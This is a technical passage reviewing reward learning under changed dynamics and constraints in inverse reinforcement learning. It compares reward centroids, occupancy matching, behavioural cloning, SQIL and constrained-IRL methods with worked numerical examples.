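Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue for the worst-case rule in a separate paper, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, which treats planning under new dynamics as one of several uses of a recovered reward. For each use, they calculate the smallest loss that a learner can guarantee given the evidence. If this loss is too large, the learner needs more evidence or must accept a weaker guarantee. They also interpret several imitation algorithms as worst-case choices, including Abbeel and Ng's, whose guarantee holds whatever the reward weights.

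The paper's example is a simulated three-lane road with various objects on it. An agent values some objects more than others, and the learner must estimate how much more the agent would gain by always steering right than by always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of evidence about the agent's preferences leave a range of feasible rewards, under which the difference could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The worst-case rule gives the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The algorithm behind these figures compares two given policies and does not search for the best policy in a new environment. The conference version, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* (ICLR 2026), has the same scope. The grid simulations do not include a worst-case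 learner.

An *average-case* method gives each feasible reward a weight w(r) and chooses the policy with the lowest weighted average suboptimality. This sounds harder than planning with a single reward, but the two are equivalent. Write V(π,r) for the return of policy π in the target environment under reward r. The learner chooses π to minimise

∫ w(r) [max over π* of V(π*,r) − V(π,r)] dr

The maximum return doesn't depend on the learner's policy, so the learner can minimise average suboptimality by maximising the average of V(π,r). Return is linear in the reward, so a policy's average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward. Planning with the average reward therefore gives the lowest average suboptimality for any weights, dynamics, starting state or constraints.

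However, the result depends on the weights and even on the scale of the rewards. Doubling a reward doubles its contribution to the average but leaves the expert's optimal behaviour unchanged.

### Why a uniform prior favours some policies

The weights can be interpreted as a prior, a probability distribution over rewards before anyone has observed the expert. Lazzati and Metelli trace the usual choice to a 2007 paper by Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir, who gave equal weight to every reward with entries between −1 and 1. Weighting rewards equally still makes some expert policies more probable than others.

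Lazzati and Metelli prove this with two states and two actions in each. In state 1, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to state 2. Both actions in state 2 keep the agent there. With a discount factor close to 1, a reward collected only once hardly matters, so the return depends almost entirely on the reward x for staying in state 1 and the rewards y and z for the two actions in state 2. Under the uniform prior, x, y and z are equally likely to be the largest.

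Staying in state 1 is therefore optimal with probability 1/3, and moving to state 2 with probability 2/3. Moving has the higher prior probability because state 2 offers two chances of a high reward. The expert also has a preferred action in state 2, so there are four deterministic policies. The two that stay in state 1 have probability 1/6 each, and the two that leave have probability 1/3 each.

Lazzati and Metelli found that the uniform prior also favours some random experts over others. In an environment with one state and two actions, it gives more weight to a soft-optimal expert who picks each action half the time than to one who picks them with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Restricting the rewards to those that depend only on the state doesn't help either. In another example, with two states, a policy that switches states at every step is optimal only if both states have exactly the same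 reward, so its prior probability is zero.

To remove the bias, Lazzati and Metelli use a new prior that is uniform over the state values V(s) and the losses g(s,a) from other actions. For an optimal expert who visits every state, V and g together determine a feasible reward r. Each V(s) lies in an interval centred on zero, and each g(s,a) lies between zero and a fixed maximum. Converting V and g into r stretches the volume of the set by an amount that depends on the policy, so they adjust the width of the interval for V to compensate. Every deterministic policy then has the same total weight.

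This holds only under the source dynamics. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which both actions in state 1 keep the agent there in the source environment, but one of them leads to state 2 in the target. For one choice of bounds, their formulas imply that under the prior, staying is optimal in the target with probability 1/3 and moving with probability 2/3. The prior is therefore biased again in the environment where the learner has to act. They reply that they use the prior to give equal weight to all the policies the expert might have demonstrated, and do not claim that the expert's reward was drawn from it.

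### The three centroids

The *reward centroid* is the average of the rewards in the bounded part of the feasible set. Under the new priors, it has a simple formula for each model of the expert.

| Model of the expert | Centroid in visited states |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the expert's action, 0 for any other |
| Soft-optimal | log π_E(a\|s) |
| Softmax | log [π_E(a\|s) / max over a′ of π_E(a′\|s)] |

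For an optimal expert, the formula follows from writing the reward as V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − g(s,a). V(s) is as likely to be positive as negative in every state, so the first two terms average to zero and only −g(s,a) remains. The loss g(s,a) is zero for the expert's action and has the same positive average for all the others, so the average reward is zero for the expert's action and the same negative number for the others. Adding a constant to every reward and then multiplying by a positive number turns these two values into 1 and 0 without changing which policy is best.

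The expert could have chosen any action in an unvisited state. On the grid, each action therefore gets the average of one 1 and four 0s, which is 1/5.

The other two formulas arise in the same way. A soft-optimal expert's reward is λ log π_E(a|s) plus terms in V, and a softmax expert's is β log [π_E(a|s)/max π_E(a′|s)] plus terms in V. The terms in V average to zero, and rescaling removes λ and β. If an expert goes right in some cell 70% of the time and up 20% of the time, the soft-optimal centroid is −0.36 for right and −1.61 for up. The softmax centroid is 0 for right and −1.25 for up.

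The proofs of these two formulas assume that the expert visits every state, but the random expert in the simulations visits only part of the grid. In the remaining cells, Lazzati and Metelli set the reward of every action to the logarithm of one in a million, about −14. This value comes from their estimation procedure, not from averaging over feasible rewards.

None of the formulas contains the source dynamics, so a learner can calculate the centroid from demonstrations alone.

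### Why averaging gives a reward for imitation

All three centroids reward the expert's actions, wherever those actions now lead. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if an optimal or softmax expert visited every state, planning with the centroid selects the expert's preferred action in every state under any dynamics. In each state, the preferred action earns the highest reward available anywhere in the environment, so the learner can collect that reward at every step, wherever it goes. For an optimal expert, the resulting policy is exactly that of behavioural cloning.

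This happens because averaging removes V, the part of the reward that shows where the expert was heading. If we replace V with −V in any feasible reward and keep g the same, the new reward is also feasible and has the same weight. If the expert's stopping cell was the most valuable on the grid under one reward, it is the least valuable under the other. Both rewards explain the demonstrations, because each contains the source dynamics in a way that makes the expert's moves optimal. With the controls reversed, optimizing the two rewards can lead to opposite destinations. The average favours neither destination and keeps only what all feasible rewards share, which is that the expert's action was at least as good as any other in each visited state.

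The preference for imitation therefore comes from the prior as much as from the demonstrations. A prior restricted to state-only rewards would produce a different average. Any such reward that makes the fixed-route expert optimal must be at least as high in the stopping cell as in any other cell on the route, because the expert could have stopped earlier. Averaging preserves this ordering, so the average would still show which cell on the route was worth reaching.

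Fu and colleagues responded to the failures of the reward log π_E(a|s) in new environments by adding assumptions that narrow the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge those failures but defend this reward because it minimises average error when no such assumptions are available. The two positions are compatible, because a reward can have the lowest average error over a very wide set and still do badly for the kinds of reward experts usually have.

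Lazzati and Metelli plan with the soft-optimal centroid but without the expert's bonus for randomness, so the learner no longer simply copies the expert and has a reason to seek out states where the expert was predictable. Suppose the expert stays put 50% of the time in cell X and 90% of the time in the neighbouring cell Y, and that in X it takes the action that now leads to Y 10% of the time. At a discount factor of 0.95, staying in X for ever has a return of −13.9, while moving to Y and staying there has a return of about −4.3. The learner therefore leaves X, although staying was the expert's most common choice there. Under the softmax centroid, staying in X has no penalty, so the learner has no reason to leave.

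### What the learners did

Lazzati and Metelli draw their results on the grid, with arrows for the action in each cell and darker shading where the agent spends more of its discounted time. For the fixed-route expert, they found the matching learner and the centroid learner "quite similar" at target discount factors of 0.7 and 0.95. Both learners tried to repeat the expert's actions in the cells where the expert had taken them. The results for the random expert were similar at 0.7 and 0.99, and the soft-optimal and softmax centroids produced much the same behaviour.

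One systematic difference is that matching gives more weight to states where the expert spent more of its discounted time, while the centroid treats all visited states alike. This affects where a learner goes when it starts outside the visited states or finds part of the route blocked.

For the fixed-route expert, both the similarity and the difference follow from the formulas. The ℓ1 distance is smallest when the overlap between the two occupancy measures is largest, so the matching learner maximises

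Σ min[d(s,a), d_E(s,a)]

The centroid learner maximises

Σ d(s,a) over the expert's state-action pairs + 1/5 × (share of time in unvisited states)

Both objectives give credit for the same pairs. Matching stops giving credit for a pair once the learner has spent the same share of its time on it as the expert did. The centroid has no such limit, and it also gives a little credit for time in unvisited cells. The simulations therefore illustrate a resemblance already built into the objectives.

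Lazzati and Metelli also include two other learners for comparison, one of which is behavioural cloning with random actions in unvisited cells. They describe its behaviour as "quite meaningless", even when the learner started in the same cell as the expert. With the controls reversed, copying the expert's first move takes the learner away from the route and into cells where it acts at random. Cloning may also break the target environment's constraints, since it ignores them.

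The other learner planned with an arbitrary reward, meant to represent best-case methods. Lazzati and Metelli randomly drew the values V between −1 and 1, randomly drew the losses, and combined them using the formula for a feasible reward. The resulting policy had little in common with the expert's.

This is weak evidence against best-case methods because, unless the paper's description contains a misprint, the reward was almost certainly not feasible. A feasible reward needs a loss of zero or more for every action that the expert rejected in a visited state, but the paper describes random losses between −0.5 and 0.5. A route with only four visited cells has 16 rejected actions, and all 16 losses would be zero or more only about once in 65,000 draws.

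Even with the signs corrected, the comparison would favour the centroid, because choosing V independently at random gives each cell a random potential, which pulls the learner in random directions under new dynamics. Practical methods of reward recovery do not choose rewards this way. Many prefer simple rewards or, like the method of Fu and colleagues, use rewards that depend only on the state.

### Scoring the learners on a four-cell route

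The simulations do not specify a true reward for the expert, so Lazzati and Metelli do not report how suboptimal any learner is. Their figures show how closely each learner's behaviour resembles the expert's, but not how well it serves the expert's aim. A route short enough to solve by hand shows how much the two can differ.

Cells 0 to 4 lie in a row from left to right. The expert starts in cell 1, chooses right three times and then stays in cell 4, so it never visits cell 0. Its discount factor is 0.7. In the target environment, the learner also starts in cell 1, but the controls are reversed. The table gives the discounted share of time in each part of the row.

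| Agent | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cells 2 and 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in the source environment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Matching, target discount 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Centroid, target discount 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching, target discount 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Centroid, target discount 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.86 |

At a discount factor of 0.7, the centroid learner plays right in cell 1, which earns 1 and takes it to cell 0. There it plays left, which earns 1/5 and takes it back to cell 1, and the cycle repeats forever. The return is (1 + 0.7 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.7²) = 2.24. Walking to cell 4 would mean three steps without reward, followed by 1 per step, for a return of only 0.7³/0.3 = 1.14. The learner's plan is the same as behavioural cloning in all four visited cells and differs only in cell 0, where cloning acts at random.

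The matching learner also starts by playing right in cell 1, but it gets no further credit once that state-action pair accounts for 30% of its time. In cell 1, it therefore plays right only 51% of the time. Otherwise it plays left, moves to cell 2 and repeats the expert's action from there. Neither learner reaches cell 4.

At a discount factor of 0.95, the return from walking to cell 4 rises to 0.95³/0.05 = 17.1, and the centroid learner goes there and stays. The matching learner spends exactly 34.3% of its discounted time in cell 4, because that was the expert's share at the source discount factor of 0.7. It spends most of the rest going back and forth between cells 0 and 1.

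Whether the learners achieve the expert's aim depends on the true reward. Each reward in the next table makes the expert optimal in the source environment. The returns use a target discount factor of 0.95, and any state-action pair not listed has a reward of 0.

| True reward | Best possible | Matching | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step in cell 4 | 17.1 | 6.9 | 17.1 |
| 1 for each of the expert's four state-action pairs | 17.1 | 13.0 | 17.1 |
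| 2 for right in cell 1, 1 for the expert's other three pairs | 20.5 | 19.0 | 17.1 |

The centroid learner does best under the first two rewards and the matching learner under the third. Under the third reward, taking right in cell 1 earns 2, so the best policy is to keep returning to cell 1 and repeating that action. The expert had no reason to do this in the source environment, where going back from cell 2 would have lost more reward than it gained at a discount factor of 0.7. The matching learner returns to cell 1 repeatedly because the expert's first step made up a large share of the expert's occupancy, and this happens to earn a high return under the third reward.

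The discount factor can matter as much as the method. If the expert only wanted to be in cell 4, the centroid learner achieves the best possible return with a discount factor of 0.95. At 0.7, both it and the matching learner get a return of zero, although 1.14 was possible. Even so, they repeat the expert's actions more than half of the time, so their behaviour would clearly resemble the expert's.

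## Starting in a state the expert never visited

On the four-cell route, the learner started in the same cell as the expert. A learner that starts in a cell outside the route has no demonstrated action to repeat. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines generalisation to include starting the task in a new state.

Behavioural cloning has nothing to copy there, so it acts at random until it happens to enter a visited state.

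Occupancy matching sets a target of zero for every state-action pair the expert never visited. Time spent in those pairs only adds to the distance from the expert's occupancy, so an unvisited state is useful only as a route back to states the expert did visit.

In reward recovery, the demonstrations constrain the rewards in unvisited states very little. If the reward can depend on the action, any rewards in an unvisited state are compatible with the demonstrations, because a low enough reward for the move into that state explains why the expert stayed away. If the reward depends only on the state, an unvisited state next to the expert's route cannot be worth more than the state the expert moved to instead, but there is no lower limit, so it could be harmless or disastrous.

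A neural network reward gives a number for every state, including those the expert never visited. *GIFT* (2026), which adapts robots' learned rewards to new settings, warns that these numbers may be "arbitrary or misleading" in states that training did not cover.

### Which visited states the learners head for

Lazzati and Metelli simulated this case with their random expert on the grid with reversed controls. They started the learner outside the visited cells and used a discount factor of 0.9 in both environments. The matching learner and both centroid learners went back towards the visited cells. The matching learner headed for the cells where the expert had spent most of its discounted time, whereas the centroid learners did not favour any visited cell over another. They present these results as drawings, without scores.

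A row of four cells, L, M, R and X, shows the same difference. The expert starts in M, moves left to L with probability 0.9 or right to R with probability 0.1, and then stays there. The learner starts in X, to the right of R, with the same controls and a discount factor of 0.9. The table gives discounted shares of time.

| Agent | L | M | R | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |
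| Matching | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Soft-optimal centroid | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The centroid learner moves to R and stays there. The expert always stayed whenever it was in R, so staying earns log 1 = 0, the highest possible reward. The matching learner gets credit for staying in R only up to the expert's share of 9%, so it moves on towards L.

The expert's nine-to-one preference for left suggests that it valued L more than R, or that it liked moving left. The centroid includes this preference only as a higher reward for left than for right in M, which makes no difference to a learner that never enters M. Matching uses the preference through the large share of time the expert spent in L. As in the corridor, though, that share could be large only because the expert passed through L early.

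### How the filler value brings the learner back

The centroid learners return because of the *filler*, the reward that the algorithm assigns to unvisited states. Suppose every action in every unvisited state earns the same filler c. If the learner reaches a visited state s after n steps, and can earn a return of W(s) from there, its total return is

c/(1 − γ) + γⁿ [W(s) − c/(1 − γ)]

where γ is the target discount factor. The first term is the return from staying outside for ever. Going back pays whenever the bracket is positive, however long the walk, because each step of the walk earns the same as a step spent anywhere else outside.

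For the soft-optimal centroid, the filler is log 10⁻⁶, or about −14, because Lazzati and Metelli set a floor of 10⁻⁶ on the estimated probabilities to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. No reward is lower, so the agent always gains by going back to a state the expert visited. The reward does not depend on how often the expert visited a state, so any visited state will do.

The softmax centroid shows how much this choice matters. It divides each probability by the largest one in the same state and takes the logarithm of the ratio as the reward. In an unvisited state all the probabilities are 10⁻⁶, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is 0, the highest possible. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by adding a rule that sets the reward to −14 in unvisited states. Without that rule, a learner given exactly the same demonstrations could stay in unvisited states forever without losing any reward.

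The size of the filler, which was introduced to keep the logarithm finite, can also change which way the learner goes. Suppose one step in one direction takes the learner to a region where the expert chose among three actions at random, so the best reward there is log(1/3), or −1.1 per step. A cell in the other direction, where the expert always stayed, earns 0 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a filler of log 10⁻⁶, the learner chooses that cell only if it is also one step away. If the smallest allowed probability were 0.05, the filler would be −3, and the learner would walk up to five steps to reach the cell.

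The filler for an optimal expert, 1/A in unvisited states with A actions, is better justified because it averages over the actions the expert might have preferred. The learner still gets more reward by returning to visited states, where the expert's action has a reward of 1. It returns because a good action is known there and would have to be guessed elsewhere. This is a reasonable way to handle ignorance, but it is not evidence that the expert wanted to be in the visited states. The filler also falls from 0.2 with 5 actions to 0.01 with 100, although the unvisited state may be just as good for the expert in both cases.

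*SR-Reward* (2025) trains its reward estimate to fall with distance from the demonstrations, so the value it fills in for unfamiliar states varies from state to state. This is meant to correct a tendency to overestimate rewards in those states, but it also treats them as bad without evidence that the expert disliked them.

### A racing car turned across the track

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) tested an earlier reward of this kind on a task with a known score. It gave the learner a reward of 1 for a demonstrated action in a demonstrated state and 0 for everything else. This reward is the optimal-expert centroid with a filler of 0 instead of 1/A.

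The method, soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), works as follows:

1. Store the demonstrations in a memory of past steps, each with a reward of 1.
2. Let the learner act, and store its own steps with a reward of 0.
3. Update the learner's action values from samples that are half demonstrations and half its own steps.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.

The updates pass value backwards from each state to the states that lead to it, so an action that leads towards demonstrated states gets a high value even if it yields no reward itself. Cloning has no such step, so the actions it produces in unfamiliar states are arbitrary.

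Reddy and colleagues tested this on Car Racing, a video game in which the learner sees only images. In the demonstrations the car starts parallel to the track. For the test they turned it 90 degrees to face the grass, a position unlike any in the demonstrations. They also tested on Lunar Lander, a landing game in which the learner sees a short numerical description of the state, using a starting position absent from the demonstrations.

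| Agent | Car Racing score, new start | Car Racing score, usual start | Lunar Lander success, new start | Lunar Lander success, usual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −21 | −68 | 10% | 4% |
| Behavioural cloning | −45 | 698 | 7% | 93% |
| GAIL | −97 | −66 | 67% | 93% |
| SQIL | 375 | 704 | 89% | 88% |
| Expert | 480 | 704 | 93% | 89% |

From the usual start, cloning nearly matched the expert in both games. From the new start, cloning tended to drive straight ahead into the grass, while SQIL learned to make a tight turn back to the road, straighten the car and then drive like the expert.

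In Car Racing, GAIL failed from the usual start as well as the new one, so its score there is not evidence of how it handles new starts. Reddy and colleagues suggest that its discriminator is hard to train on images. Lunar Lander is a fairer test of occupancy matching. From the new start in that environment, GAIL succeeded far more often than cloning but less often than SQIL.

Variants of SQIL on Lunar Lander support the explanation that value has to propagate backwards. Success from the new start fell from 89% to 41% when the discount factor was set to zero, which stops this propagation, and to 12% without the learner's own experience.

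SQIL and GAIL were trained from the new start. The experiment shows that the reward is enough to teach a learner to return to the demonstrated states when it can train from that start, but it does not test how an already trained policy would handle an unfamiliar state. Car Racing also favours returning, because the demonstrated states lie along the track and the task is to drive along it.

### Recent tests from unfamiliar starts

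Standard benchmarks vary the starting state, but often too little to test a learner well. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) recorded one sequence of expert actions in MountainCar, a simple control task, and replayed it from 100 other starts. The average score was −104.87, better than the −110 at which the task counts as solved. In Hopper, a task with a simulated one-legged robot, they copied the expert's action from the most similar demonstrated state at each step. This scored 3,530, against 3,536 for the expert. Success from new starts in these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a learner understands the task.

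In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) moved the start much further from the demonstrations. Their simulated vehicle had to reach a point 10 metres east and 10 metres north of the origin. The learners had four demonstrations, all starting within about a metre of the origin. In the test, vehicles started anywhere in a 40 × 40 metre square, facing in random directions, and had 10 seconds to drive.

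Han and colleagues compared GAIL with a learner trained on a similar matching objective. Unlike GAIL, this learner keeps the discriminator's reward after training, along with a value function that estimates future reward from each state, and uses both to plan while driving. It succeeded from many more starting positions than GAIL, although it planned at most 3 metres ahead and the goal could be 15 times as far away. Many vehicles controlled by GAIL or behavioural cloning stayed near where they started, even when that was close to the demonstrations. Often this was because they had started facing away from the goal.

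Unlike GAIL, the planner had an approximate model of how the vehicle moves. When Han and colleagues made the planner learn this model from the same experience as GAIL, it still did better than GAIL but took longer routes from distant starts. They also tested the methods on a small real car, using a single demonstration. GAIL's policy strayed from the demonstrated path by 0.56 metres on average over its best five laps. A planner using GAIL's reward strayed by 0.37 metres, and their full method by 0.17 metres.

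These results favour keeping a reward and planning with it, but the reward alone was not enough. Without the value function, many vehicles that started facing the wrong way drove at random and never returned, because the discriminator's reward gave them little guidance. The value function must extrapolate to most of the square, and the four demonstrations do not guarantee that it will do so correctly. The simulated test also scores where a vehicle ends up, so it does not penalise a detour that arrives in time.

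Another response is to move objects until the scene resembles the training data. The robot in *Prepare Before You Act* (Dai, Keyser and Losey, 2025) does this before running its learned policy, for example by turning a cup so that its handle is easier to grasp. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead describes a method that learns routes back to the expert's states from recordings of less skilled behaviour.

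### When going back is a mistake

Returning to states the expert visited is the wrong response if another route to the expert's goal is shorter. For example, an agent in a ring of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9 clockwise, can move one cell either way or stay. The true reward is 1 per step in cell 4, and the discount factor is 0.9. The expert starts in cell 0, moves clockwise to cell 4 and stays there. The learner starts in cell 8, and nothing else changes.

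| Method | Route | Steps to cell 4 | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with the true reward | anticlockwise through 7, 6 and 5 | 4 | 6.56 |
| Optimal-expert centroid | clockwise through 9 and 0 | 6 | 5.31 |
| Occupancy matching, ℓ1 | clockwise through 9 and 0 | 6 | 5.31 |
| Behavioural cloning | random until it enters a visited cell | varies | 3.00 |

The centroid learner goes clockwise because cell 0 is only two steps away, and from there it can earn a reward of 1 at every step by following the expert. The matching learner also goes clockwise because this route puts 81% of its discounted time on the expert's state-action pairs, the most any policy can achieve from cell 8. Neither objective gives extra credit for reaching cell 4 sooner.

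In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a related problem in rewards learned under the soft-optimal model. In a task where an agent must reach the centre of a flat area, these rewards were high only close to the four demonstrated paths, so an agent starting elsewhere got little useful guidance. They instead adjust the reward until a policy trained on it reproduces the demonstrations, and they report that the resulting rewards generalise better.

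The short route around the ring is better only if the unvisited cells are safe. The demonstrations give no information about this, since clockwise was the shorter way from cell 0 in any case. If entering cell 6 carried a penalty of 10, the expert would have behaved the same way, but the learner's return from going anticlockwise would fall from 6.56 to −1.54. Assuming that cell 9 is safe and this is the only possible hazard, going back to the expert's route is better whenever the probability of the hazard is above about 15%.

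## New constraints that block part of the expert's route

In the ring, the learner could not tell whether cell 6 was safe. In other cases it knows that some cells are off limits in the target environment, for example because a road has closed since the expert's drive. Such constraints matter most when they block part of the expert's route.

Occupancy matching and reward recovery handle the closure in the same way, while behavioural cloning ignores it. If every blocked cell has a positive cost and the budget is zero, the cost condition in the linear program rules out every occupancy measure that puts weight on a blocked cell. The matching learner then picks the remaining measure closest to the expert's, and the reward learner picks the one that maximises Σ r(s,a) d(s,a). The recovered reward does not change, because it comes from the source environment. A budget above zero allows occasional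 visits to blocked cells, and the best permitted policy may then have to choose some actions at random.

### Going round the obstacle or stopping short of it

Lazzati and Metelli added an obstacle of blocked cells to the grid with reversed controls and used their random expert. At a target discount factor of 0.9, the matching learner went round the obstacle to reach the cells the expert had visited on the far side, while the soft-optimal centroid learner went to visited cells closer to its starting point. At 0.99, the centroid learner also went round. These results are again shown only as drawings, without scores. Both the controls and the permitted cells differ from those in the source environment.

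A smaller example with unchanged controls shows the effect of the obstacle alone. Cells N, M and F lie in a row. The expert, whose discount factor is 0.9, starts in N, where it stays or moves right with equal probability. Once it leaves, it passes through M to F and stays there. In the target environment M is off limits, but a detour through three cells the expert never visited connects N to F. The table gives discounted shares of time.

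| Agent | N | M | Detour | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Matching, target discount 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Centroid, target discount 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Centroid, target discount 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

Staying in N reduces the matching learner's distance from the expert's occupancy only until its share of time there reaches the expert's 9%. After that, it can reduce the distance further only in F, so it would take the detour however long it was.

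The centroid learner can stay in N forever, with a reward of log ½, or −0.69, per step. The detour takes four steps at −13.8 each, the reward for actions the expert never took, after which the learner receives 0 per step in F. At a discount factor of 0.9, staying has a return of −6.9 and the detour −47.5. At 0.99, the returns are −69.3 and −54.4. The higher discount factor favours the detour because it gives more weight to the later steps, where the learner benefits from being in F. With these rewards, staying is better than a detour of any length at 0.9, but detours of up to five steps are better than staying at 0.99.

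Which learner does better under the expert's reward depends on why the expert lingered in N. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, staying in N is worth 0.81 per step and staying in F is worth 1. The expert was then indifferent between waiting in N and moving on. Now that the route to F is longer, the best policy is to stay in N. The centroid learner gets the maximum return of 8.1, and the matching learner gets 6.7. Suppose instead that only F has any value, at 1 per step, and that moving right from N carries a penalty of 8.1. The expert was again indifferent, but the longer route avoids the penalty. The matching learner gets 6.0 out of a possible 6.6, and the centroid learner gets 0.

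In N, a cloned policy would move right half the time and enter M. Deleting the forbidden action and rescaling the probabilities of the others would keep the policy out of M but leave it in N forever, whatever the discount factor.

### When the expert was the one under constraint

A delivery driver who never takes a short cut may dislike it or may not be allowed to use it. The difference matters only when the learner has to drive somewhere the ban does not apply.

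Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an expert that maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness while keeping within cost budgets. The learner knows the costs and budgets but not the reward. They prove that this expert behaves exactly like an unconstrained expert with the reward

r(s,a) − Σᵢ ξᵢ cᵢ(s,a)

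Here cᵢ is the cost in constraint i, and ξᵢ ≥ 0 is that constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is zero unless the expert uses up the budget. A learner that ignores the constraints can therefore explain the expert's behaviour perfectly, but the reward it recovers includes the multipliers, which depend on the source environment's dynamics and budgets.

Their simplest example has one state and two actions with true rewards of 0 and 2. With λ = 1, an unconstrained expert would choose the second action 88% of the time. Under a constraint that caps this at 75%, the expert chooses it 75% of the time. A learner that ignores the cap infers a reward difference of log(0.75/0.25), or 1.1, which is 0.9 too low because of the constraint. If the cap is then removed, the learner still chooses the second action only 75% of the time.

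Even if the learner models the cap, it can infer only that the true difference is at least 1.1, because any such difference would have taken the expert up to the cap. In general, constraints add the term Σᵢ ξᵢ cᵢ(s,a) to the formula for a soft-optimal expert's feasible rewards. Each ξᵢ can be any non-negative number if the expert used up the corresponding budget, and is zero otherwise. Each binding constraint therefore leaves one more number undetermined, in addition to the state values V.

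Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that reward inference *generalises* to a set of new environments if all the rewards it leaves feasible lead to the same optimal behaviour in each of them. Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The set of permitted policies is not degenerate (Slater's condition).
- The expert is optimal for some reward in the class that the learner considers.
- The bonus for randomness is strictly concave and steep enough to keep every action in use, as entropy is.

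Under these assumptions, inference generalises to all small changes in the dynamics and to every possible budget if and only if it determines the true reward up to an added constant. If the learner considers every possible reward and there is more than one state, inference never determines the reward this precisely.

Restricting the candidate rewards can allow the expert's behaviour to determine the reward exactly. This holds if every candidate is a weighted sum of fixed features and no candidate other than zero can also be written as a shaping term plus a combination of the constraint costs. Checking the second condition requires the source dynamics and the costs. The results do not cover a budget of zero, because the proofs require a permitted policy that gives every state-action pair a positive occupancy.

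They tested the theory on a grid of 36 cells. Each move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The true reward is 0.5 in two cells and zero elsewhere. Two constraints each limit the expert to spending at most 2% of its discounted time in a particular rectangle of cells. The learner receives the expert's exact occupancy measure and considers one of two classes of state-only rewards. The small class allows non-zero rewards only in the 20 cells on the edge of the grid and meets the condition above. The large class allows them in all 36 cells and fails the condition because it contains the constraint costs.

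The table gives the loss in the expert's objective, including the bonus for randomness, on the scale of shares.

| Constraints during inference | Reward class | Loss with the same budgets | Loss with the constraints lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled | Edge cells | below 10⁻¹⁴ | below 10⁻¹² |
| Modelled | All cells | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.0017 |
| Ignored | Edge cells | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignored | All cells | 0.010 | 0.59 |

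When the learner ignored the constraints, the larger class fitted the source environment ten times better than the edge class but did twice as badly once the constraints were removed. The larger class has a separate reward for every cell, so it can represent the effect of the constraints as penalties on the rectangles, and these penalties remain after the rectangles open. The edge class cannot fully represent that effect, so it fits the source environment poorly.

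Modelling the constraints mattered far more here than meeting the condition for exact identification. The large class lost only 0.0017 even though it fails that condition. The test changed only the budgets, so it provides no evidence about new dynamics.

The choice of reward class also mattered when demonstrations were limited. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compared two bounds on the reward weights. Bounding the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours rewards that are zero in most cells, brought the recovered reward much closer to the true one, even when the learner ignored the constraints. This bound suited the true reward, which was zero in all but two cells.

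### Inferring the constraint instead of the reward

Sometimes the learner knows the reward but not the constraints. For example, it may know where a driver is going but not which rules the driver follows. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that a requirement such as not hitting pedestrians is more natural as a hard constraint than as a penalty in the reward.

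The usual method, *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, alternates between two steps, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes:

1. Compute the best policy for the known reward under the current estimate of the constraint.
2. Compare it with the expert's behaviour and revise the constraint to rule out what the expert avoided.

The process ends when the policy reproduces the demonstrations. Reward that the expert passed up is evidence of a constraint, because an otherwise optimal expert would have taken the higher-earning action if it had been allowed.

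A simpler method adds a correction to the known reward until the expert becomes optimal without any constraint. Earlier work had found that this correction performed better than constraint inference in the environment where it was learned. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare how the two methods perform when transferred to other environments.

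Yue and colleagues give the example of a grid two cells wide and five high. The agent starts at the bottom left, the goal at the top left is worth 10, and the middle cell of the left column is forbidden. The discount factor is 0.7. In the cell just below the forbidden one, going up is worth 4.9 and going right, as the expert does, is worth 2.4. Any penalty above 2.5 on the forbidden cell makes the expert's route optimal, and they use 3.

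In the target environment the goal is worth 20, and moves from four of the cells are partly random. Going up is now worth 9.8 before the penalty and 6.8 after it, while going right is worth about 4.0, so the learner goes up through the forbidden cell. Doubling the goal's value would have caused this even if the dynamics had not changed. An inferred constraint with a budget of zero still excludes the cell, however large the reward is.

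A penalty of 100 would have explained the expert's behaviour equally well and kept the learner out in both environments. Yue and colleagues prove that a correction fails under certain conditions on the rewards and dynamics, not that every feasible correction fails. A hard constraint has the advantage that the learner does not have to guess the size of the penalty.

For hard constraints, they also state a guarantee. It covers state-action pairs that break the constraint and would earn more than the expert's choice in both environments. Any feasible inferred cost, they argue, keeps the learner from using those pairs in the target. The guarantee is narrower than it looks for two reasons:

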